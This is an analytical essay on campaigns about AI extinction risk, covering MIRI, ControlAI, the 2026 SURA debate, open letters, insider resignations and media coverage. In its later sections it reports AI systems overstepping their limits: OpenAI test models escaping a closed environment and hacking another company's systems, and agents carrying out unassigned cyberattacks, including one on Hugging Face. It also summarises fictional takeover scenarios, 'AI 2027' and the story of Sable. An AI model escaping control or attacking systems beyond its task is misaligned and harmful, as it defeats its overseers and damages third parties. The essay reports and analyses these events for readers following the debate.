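MIRI has tried several strategies. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach superintelligence as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012, the period of the Summit, it mainly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk and in solving problems well.

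When the institute (now MIRI) sold the Summit in December 2012, it was becoming "a more research-focused organization", as Singularity University put it. From 2013 it worked on what it called agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions and pursue goals. It also tried to give a good start to the new field of alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims people want them to. MIRI later explained that it had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop dangerous AI, which had looked very hard to reach and enforce. Its outreach in those years was therefore for people who might do the technical work.

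In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI began to scale back its alignment research at about that time.

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would now probably come before research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, were better than some of his colleagues had expected, which suggested that less time was left. He had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough. But the public and policymakers had responded more reasonably to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer,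 opened by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

A popular article and an attentive senator suggest that people are aware of the issue, and perhaps that some agree, but they don't show that anyone would vote for a halt. MIRI didn't claim much more. It thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

A reader of the announcement thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. If so, their failure is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

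MIRI also chose an unusually blunt message. Its communications strategy of May 2024 aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI feared that politicians, who are used to compromise, would weaken such a law until it no longer worked unless they understood that the alternative was everyone's death. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book with the same message, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But MIRI did not abandon insiders. It saw public communication as a way to support its policy work, and its review of the new strategy's first year left out some activities because they required discretion.

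### Placing fellows in government

Members of Congress rely on small staffs that seldom include anyone who knows much about AI. Policy fellowships supply people who do. The organisation that runs a fellowship recruits candidates with technical knowledge, teaches them how government works and introduces them to congressional offices and federal agencies. An office that likes a candidate takes them on, usually for a year or two, while the organisation typically pays the salary. The fellow can then brief the politician, meet lobbyists and help draft bills. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress in roughly this way since 1973.

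In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for congressional committees dealing with technology. Critics complained that the network was drawing Congress's attention to remote catastrophes and away from present harms. They also thought it favoured licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

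Horizon replied that it did not promote a policy agenda. It says that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work, and that fellows answer to the offices that host them. Even if this is true, it may not fully answer the critics, because a foundation doesn't need to instruct a fellow who already shares its worries. Anyone else with money can also fund fellows. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had helped to pay for AI fellows in the Senate.

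It is very hard to tell what a fellow changed, because a good adviser's work appears under a politician's name. There is better evidence about RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Politico reported that RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Insiders had obtained a real rule within months, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, with very little public protest.

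### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a London non-profit, campaigns first in private and then in public. Its staff write to legislators they have never met and ask for a meeting. There they explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the legislator to sign a statement that treats this as a threat to national security. ControlAI then cites the number of signatures when approaching other legislators. It believes that lack of awareness is the main obstacle, and that each supporter makes the next meeting slightly easier to get.

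*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The MPs who signed made up about 7% of the House of Commons. The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister responsible for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, among the signatories.

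These numbers suggest about three signatures for every four meetings. ControlAI gives a lower rate, saying that about one in two of the British lawmakers it briefs sign, and its *2025 Impact report* puts the number of parliamentarians briefed at over 200. The figures are compatible if several legislators attended some of the meetings. One in two is still high, although a politician who agrees to meet a group called ControlAI is probably more sympathetic than average.

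ControlAI also asks the public to write to politicians, with much less success. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. But an email takes a volunteer only a few minutes, and receiving so many may have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

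Politicians risk little by signing a statement, so what supporters did afterwards is better evidence. The House of Lords held two debates, and ControlAI also credits its work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. An amendment proposed in the Commons would create binding powers against catastrophic risks from AI, though the House had not yet considered it when the analysis appeared. This is impressive for a group with fewer than 15 staff. But nearly half of the Westminster signatories sit in the Lords and never face voters, so their support cannot show whether MPs would risk anything for the cause. In the United States, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but that total does not separate legislators from staff.

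### Did publicity make AI a partisan issue?

AI's dangers received far more publicity in 2025 than in 2021. If publicity tends to divide the parties, polls from 2025 should show some division. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been noticeably more worried than Democrats in 2021, so the gap closed while publicity grew. Schneier on Security cites the 2025 poll in arguing that the parties' manoeuvres over AI owe more to political dynamics than to ideology.

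The parties disagreed more about whom to trust to regulate AI. Pew also found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president, in which case the gap could reverse under a Democrat.

Two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One party could not have produced that result alone. Even if Democrats had made up 55% of the electorate and all of them had agreed, about a quarter of the other voters would have had to agree too.

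Politicians and activists are also divided, but not neatly by party. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a debate among many competing camps. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies six, including the "Tech Right" and the "MAGA Populists", which compete for influence among Republicans. Democrats won the midterms, but *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that pressure to act on AI will split them because so many different kinds of Democrat won.

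So by 2026 publicity had not polarised the issue as predicted, at least among voters. But the polls asked about AI in general, and people who agree about data centres might still divide by party over a ban on superintelligence. The risk of polarisation may also grow now that one party controls Congress and will get the credit or blame for AI laws. Republicans could oppose those laws for the same reason Democrats objected to DOGE's use of AI.

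### Stop the developers, or keep the best ones ahead?

Advocates spent November 2026 arguing about what to ask of AI companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe the choice as either convincing developers to stop advancing AI or making sure the most responsible ones are in the lead. The disagreement is old. According to *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, people who want to race typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first.

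Alexander had started the argument on 31 October. He supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C, in case governments cannot agree to pause. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can, then stop together just before building superintelligence. They spend their lead, say six months, trying to make their systems safe with help from very advanced AI, and release a superintelligence just before their rivals catch up. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if the race cannot be stopped.

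Alexander was arguing against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that a company that understands the danger should stop even if its rivals continue, and that its employees should resign even if they think it is better than the others. Alexander objects that this would sacrifice Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of a pause, and that if the most careful people leave, less careful ones will make the final decisions.

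The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 2 November in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else would build it" is not good enough. He also thinks employees who resign and raise the alarm clearly help the campaign for a pause and may help Plan C. But he agrees that it makes sense to work for a pause while preparing for failure, and he denies that most people in the field wanted everyone to stop unilaterally with no fallback.

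Much of this depends on how likely Plan C is to work. Alexander gave a really good version of it an over 90% chance, reasoning that excellent execution would cut his 25% estimate of the overall risk of doom to a little less than half. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If he is right, Plan C mainly determines which company causes the catastrophe. Neither man has data to settle the matter, and Alexander's figure is an adjustment to a guess.

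Other advocates took the argument to Anthropic's investors. On 18 November, a day before the company was due to list its shares, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Tegmark, who signed the statement, claimed that Anthropic's leaders boasted to prospective investors that self-improvement was a "competitive advantage". Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

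Soares signed too, and the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a "rare coalition". The coalition included Steven Pinker, who had seen no reason to believe in a coming singularity, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. These people can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical without agreeing that AI might take over, and the statement does not demand that anyone stop. Anthropic also backed Public First, which spent more than $63 million on the midterms to elect supporters of stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit. Advocates who damage the company may therefore be hurting one of their own side's funders.

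Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has donated to MIRI, joined the debate on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA*, a reply he made with what he called medium confidence. He accused Alexander of abandoning a principle Alexander had once defended, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Buterin argued that any developer can decide it is the responsible one and must therefore go faster, and that a developer that is wrong about this will find Plan C just as attractive as one that is right. He saw little practical difference between Plan C and the plans of people who openly want the United States to dominate AI.

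Plan C also requires a lead. Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026 Mozilla estimated the best downloadable models were slightly more than four months behind the leading closed American ones. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead could be longer. If it isn't, they would have about four months to solve a problem that MIRI worked on for most of two decades, though they would have much more capable AI to help them.

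## What do open letters and warnings by insiders achieve?

The critics who published a statement against Anthropic the day before its planned share listing used a method that people worried about AI had relied on for more than a decade. Signed statements let reporters cover a strange claim they cannot check, that AI might one day overpower humanity, by reporting who believes it. A reporter can confirm, for example, that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, has signed a sentence to that effect. A politician can then cite the statement without having to defend the idea alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did this in September 2023, when she read a one-sentence warning about extinction to the European Parliament and attributed it to hundreds of developers, academics and other experts.

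An open letter can also show a researcher who has kept quiet for fear of ridicule that senior colleagues agree. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge". People have common knowledge when they share a view and each knows that the others share it. This matters because no single company thinks it can slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows. A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs some sign that they feel the same way. The letter provided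 one, although employees cannot commit their employers to anything.

### Breadth against precision

Every demand in an open letter gives somebody a reason not to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the July 2026 letter for leaving few such reasons. The letter asks for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development, but does not ask anyone to use them yet. It refers to "pacing", avoids words like "pause" and "shutdown", and mentions a risk of losing control without spelling out how bad the result might be. An employee who thinks it is too early to slow down, or who doubts that AI could kill everyone, could therefore still sign. Mowshowitz himself would have gone further, and Fortune (2026) called the same language careful and slightly vague.

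The table compares this letter with four earlier texts. The Future of Life Institute organised those from January 2015, March 2023 and October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety organised the one from May 2023.

| Text | Demand | Length | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | A few paragraphs | Over 8,000 in the end, many of them AI researchers | About $7 million in grants by July |
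| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | About 600 words | Over 30,000 | No leading company announced a pause |
| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | 22 words | Hundreds of experts, executives and public figures | Britain announced a summit eight days later |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 30 words | Over 50,000 | No country adopted a ban in the following months |
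| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing tools to control the pace of AI | About 160 words | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support; Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September |

Drastic demands lose the support of the people best able to carry them out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement of May 2023, which did not commit them to any specific action. None of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier, and none signed the call for a prohibition in 2025. Those two letters made the most drastic demands and attracted the most signatures, but anyone could sign them online. The Future of Life Institute had to remove false signatures from the pause letter, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with it.

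### What followed the five texts

The 2015 research letter came out of the Puerto Rico conference and called for research that one rich person could fund. Within days, Elon Musk announced that he would. He had attended the conference, though, so the conversations there may have persuaded him without the letter, and the people who signed in later months were too late to influence his gift. The letter probably did more for the researchers who applied for his money, because it came with a list of topics that prominent colleagues considered respectable.

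The pause letter of March 2023 did not bring about the pause it called for. Companies kept training larger models, and Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company in July. But the letter attracted a great deal of attention. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law called parts of it alarmist but agreed with what they saw as its core message, and asked for a world summit on AI. The letter may therefore have helped bring about the Bletchley summit that November, though nobody has shown that the British government would have acted differently without it.

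The pause letter also annoyed potential allies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the criticism it drew from researchers who work on harms such as biased decisions about jobs and credit. They objected that it put speculative dangers ahead of present harm, and unions and rights groups later objected to Bletchley for the same reason. The quarrel was several years old, but Bristow and colleagues think that open letters and press coverage made it more prominent and that it affected trust between the two groups, even though both doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously and both support many of the same policies. This was a disadvantage for a campaign that needed a legislative majority.

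The May 2023 statement took nearly the opposite approach. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors signed, along with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the company heads. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

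No other text in the table was followed so quickly by a government response, but the statement may not have caused it. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. Private persuasion may have produced the summit, with the statement making it easier for Sunak to justify in public. The statement's demand was also so broad that he could satisfy it in almost any way he liked. Holding a two-day meeting arguably counted as treating extinction as a priority, but it would not have met a demand for a six-month pause.

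In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a concrete demand, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter described the supporters, who included Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, as a bipartisan coalition. This statement is the only one of the five texts whose signatories asked for a measure that would directly prevent AI dominance, but it has produced the fewest visible results. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence eleven months later, but in response to a resignation. The statement may have made the idea more familiar to him and his voters, though this is a guess.

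The companies welcomed the July 2026 letter more quickly than the others. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support. Sam Altman said on a podcast the day the letter was published that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But the week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company's systems, which gave Altman reason enough to say this even without the letter. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also called for an international standards body shortly before the letter appeared. The letter seems more a sign that opinion inside the companies had shifted than the cause of the shift.

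More signatures followed. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported 1,293, including one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324.

The drafters distinguished between preparing to slow down and actually slowing down, but press coverage lost that distinction on the first day. Gold wrote that the employees had urged the US government to slow the pace of AI development, which they had avoided asking for. The Next Web reported more accurately that they had asked for a way to slow AI. Vague wording can thus attract cautious signatories whose names then appear under a bolder headline. That may help the cause for a while, but some of them may be slower to sign the next letter.

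### Insiders who speak alone

A single employee can show that she holds a view strongly enough to lose something over it, though not that the view is widespread. An insider who resigns in public is more believable because most insiders have good reasons not to. AI companies have sometimes made the potential loss quite large. In June 2024, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of whom stayed anonymous. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them, and they asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk.

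Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) says he wanted mainly to be free to criticise the company. Hinton denied this at the time. He said he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Because his complaint was about the technology, it was difficult to dismiss as a grudge against an employer. The pause letter came out about five weeks before his departure and the one-sentence statement about four weeks after it, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the three events on politicians that spring.

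Jacob Coxon was almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On the social network X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* put the number of views at more than 125 million. One person can account for several views, but very few warnings about AI have probably reached as many people.

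Coxon's former colleagues made his warning harder to ignore. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* adds that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he thought current models posed a relatively low risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more worried.

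Insiders are well placed to report what people in the industry believe, but their reports are much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would as the pressure grew. This was a forecast that an outsider with the same understanding of the technology and the competition could also have made.

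Politicians responded to Coxon's post within a day or two. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime television show. He also recalled that Musk had told him the year before that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20%. Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation. That is a strong claim to make four days after a resignation, and International Business Times reported that Cruz and Sanders had already been working on separate bills. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already wanted Congress to pass.

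Lieu's joke probably describes fairly well what Coxon achieved in those first days. He gave politicians who already had views and bills an occasion to talk about them and an attentive audience. He also prompted some new action. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify on 5 October while the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Polls also moved in September, but too much else happened that month to credit him with the change.

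Amodei had no need to resign. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had assigned to them, among them the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

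1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access to its work, much as if they were employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments, because the law may not allow some of these agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

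Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Of the three individuals, the one who stayed in his job got the most concrete result, because he could make a promise for his company and pressure a competitor to match it. He had much less influence over governments. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. The complaint had some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

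Some newspapers misreported the evidence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called the break-in at Hugging Face an "experiment", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described it as part of a joint project between the two companies. A reader of either article would have missed the alarming part, that Hugging Face was the victim.

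In November Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he set out principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully people build AI. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to believe this to justify what Anthropic is doing. Anthropic hopes to set an example that its rivals will copy, but Mowshowitz thinks they also copy its race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

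### Are the warnings advertising?

Even before these essays, some people suspected that Amodei's warnings served his business. When a company says its product is powerful enough to end civilisation, it is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Quartz read an essay he published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement", and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By September Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing, and some readers took his call for a slowdown as marketing for the listing.

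Another charge, related to Max von Thun's point about cheaper rivals, is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Two weeks before signing the one-sentence statement in 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable AI models. Yet in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Critics of regulatory capture would expect this combination, although a sincere person can also favour one law and dislike another. Amodei's plan is open to the same charge because he wants action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic would gain commercially from that action even if AI posed no danger.

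On the other hand, a limit on how fast frontier AI can advance restricts the leading companies most. A company a year behind could continue at its current pace and catch up. If Amodei wanted only to protect Anthropic's position, slowing the leaders would be an odd choice, unless the limits also stopped other companies from catching up.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the broader claim that talk of extinction inflates the industry and distracts people from present harms. They point out that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. They also note that executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played risks down. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised three of the five letters, so readers may want to suspect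 self-interest here too. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it sounds, because warnings about an AI system suggest that it is very capable, which may well attract customers, while warnings about cigarettes don't make them more appealing.

The best reply to the charge that these warnings are advertising is that people with no financial stake in AI companies have signed them too. Many of the professors who signed the 2023 statement neither worked for an AI company nor held shares in one. Hinton gave up a position at Google. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. If the warnings were an advertising campaign, all these people would have to be part of it, along with the employees who objected to their own companies' confidentiality agreements.

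A self-interested person can also be right. AI systems might escape control even if Amodei is exaggerating the danger to sell shares. But the 22-word statement contained no argument that readers could judge for themselves. It relied on the authority of its signatories, so critics reasonably asked what they stood to gain. Campaigners who rely on authority have to accept such questions, but they can reduce the problem by recruiting people without a financial interest and by publishing the reasoning that a short statement leaves out.

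### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

Members of the public who rejected the 2023 statement mostly had other objections. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For a follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it recruited 1,101 other Americans online and asked whether they agreed and why. Researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could count under more than one.

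The most common objection, in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. One commenter concluded from Siri's unreliable dictation that the danger was a long way off. Only 8.8% argued that people would always control AI, and 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

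Distrust of the AI companies was not among the themes, perhaps because the researchers asked about the statement rather than the people behind it. Still, its absence suggests that the dispute over hype matters more to commentators than to the public.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helped the statement get news coverage, but many people gave it as their reason for rejecting the statement. Some of them might support a law on AI while refusing to rank AI alongside nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations, that the sample did not represent the whole population, and that the survey did not test whether a different wording would have won more support. The comments also date from 2023, and people who judged AI by Siri then may judge it differently now.

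Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Climate change came up especially often. Campaigners who expect young people to support them readily may find that many are already worried about a different catastrophe.

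## How do journalists, books and films carry the issue to a wide audience?

Most people who know about an open letter on AI learned of it from a journalist. AI dominance is an awkward subject for journalists because it hasn't happened yet. A reporter investigating a biased hiring program can interview an applicant it rejected, but AI dominance has no victims to interview. Reporters also can't check how likely it is. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from nearly zero to over 90%, and a reader who sees one expert from each end may conclude only that nobody knows. Science fiction has made the idea of AI dominance familiar, but also easy to laugh at.

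AI gets into the news more easily when there is a recent event to report. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days, which gave reporters a conflict between well-known people to cover. Xian and colleagues, cited by Bruinsma and colleagues, studied mostly American news and found that coverage of generative AI jumped at the time of technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

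Documents help too, because a reporter can verify them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

But these stories were about how companies and chatbots behave. A reader could follow all the coverage of the fight over Altman's job without learning why anyone thinks AI might take power. Advocates usually have to write that explanation themselves.

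### An article, a scenario and a book

An opinion article lets a writer make a prediction that no news reporter could confirm. Eliezer Yudkowsky published one in *Time* in March 2023, a week after the pause letter, which he had not signed because he thought it asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, so he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He added that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

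The next day a Fox News reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. Many critics focused on the airstrike and accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, although he meant that governments should enforce an international agreement. Writing the article himself did not let him control which parts other people repeated. The article was popular enough to raise awareness, but like Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*, it gave worried readers little to do.

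Some writers use scenarios to make the danger easier to imagine. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes, almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming, then uses its AI to speed up AI research. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its best system is pursuing its own aims, and a small committee must decide whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is close behind, and the AI cooperates until it no longer needs people, then kills them with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people survive, though a handful of them hold enormous power.

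The authors said that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, mentioned in an interview that May that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Even though he had read it, his answer was close to the reasoning that leads to disaster in the scenario's first ending.

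Detail makes a scenario vivid but also less likely to come true, since every added event is another thing that has to happen. Yet the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. "AI 2027" may therefore persuade some readers because its detail makes it seem more likely, when it should do the opposite. The date is also a problem, because if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, critics will be able to say that the prediction failed, even though Kokotajlo already thought 2028 somewhat more likely when he published.

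A book has room for arguments that an article leaves out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow an AI system by training it and don't choose its aims directly. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to like energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something its makers never intended. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and kills everyone.

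*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reached the New York Times bestseller list, but this is weak evidence that it found new readers. A few thousand sales in one week can be enough to make the list, and MIRI had asked its supporters to order copies in advance so that they would all count towards the first week. Many of those sales may have been to people who had agreed with Yudkowsky for a decade. But publication also gave newspapers and broadcasters a reason to discuss the book's argument, and many more people probably read a review or heard an interview than bought the book.

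Some of those reviews were hostile. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Other reviewers found it clear, and it carried praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had no obvious reason to promote a fringe idea. Such praise lends an idea credibility, as a prominent signature on an open letter does.

### Films and online video

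*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas that March. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for a film about Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. He interviewed people who expect AI to kill everyone, people who expect it to cure diseases, and then the heads of several AI companies.

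Roher's film makes up for the lack of victims by giving viewers his own child to worry about. It also gives optimists a lot of time, as the Singularity Summit did, and the word "apocaloptimist" suggests that a viewer can accept both the hopeful and the fearful view. This probably makes the film easier to watch than a two-hour warning, but it may also leave people more interested in AI than determined to do anything about it.

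Research on *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about sudden climate change, shows how hard it is to move national opinion with a film. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that viewers were more worried about global warming than people who had not seen it, though some viewers may have been more worried beforehand. Only about a tenth of adults had seen the film, too few to shift national opinion much even if it had persuaded all of them. Few documentaries sell as many tickets as a Hollywood disaster film.

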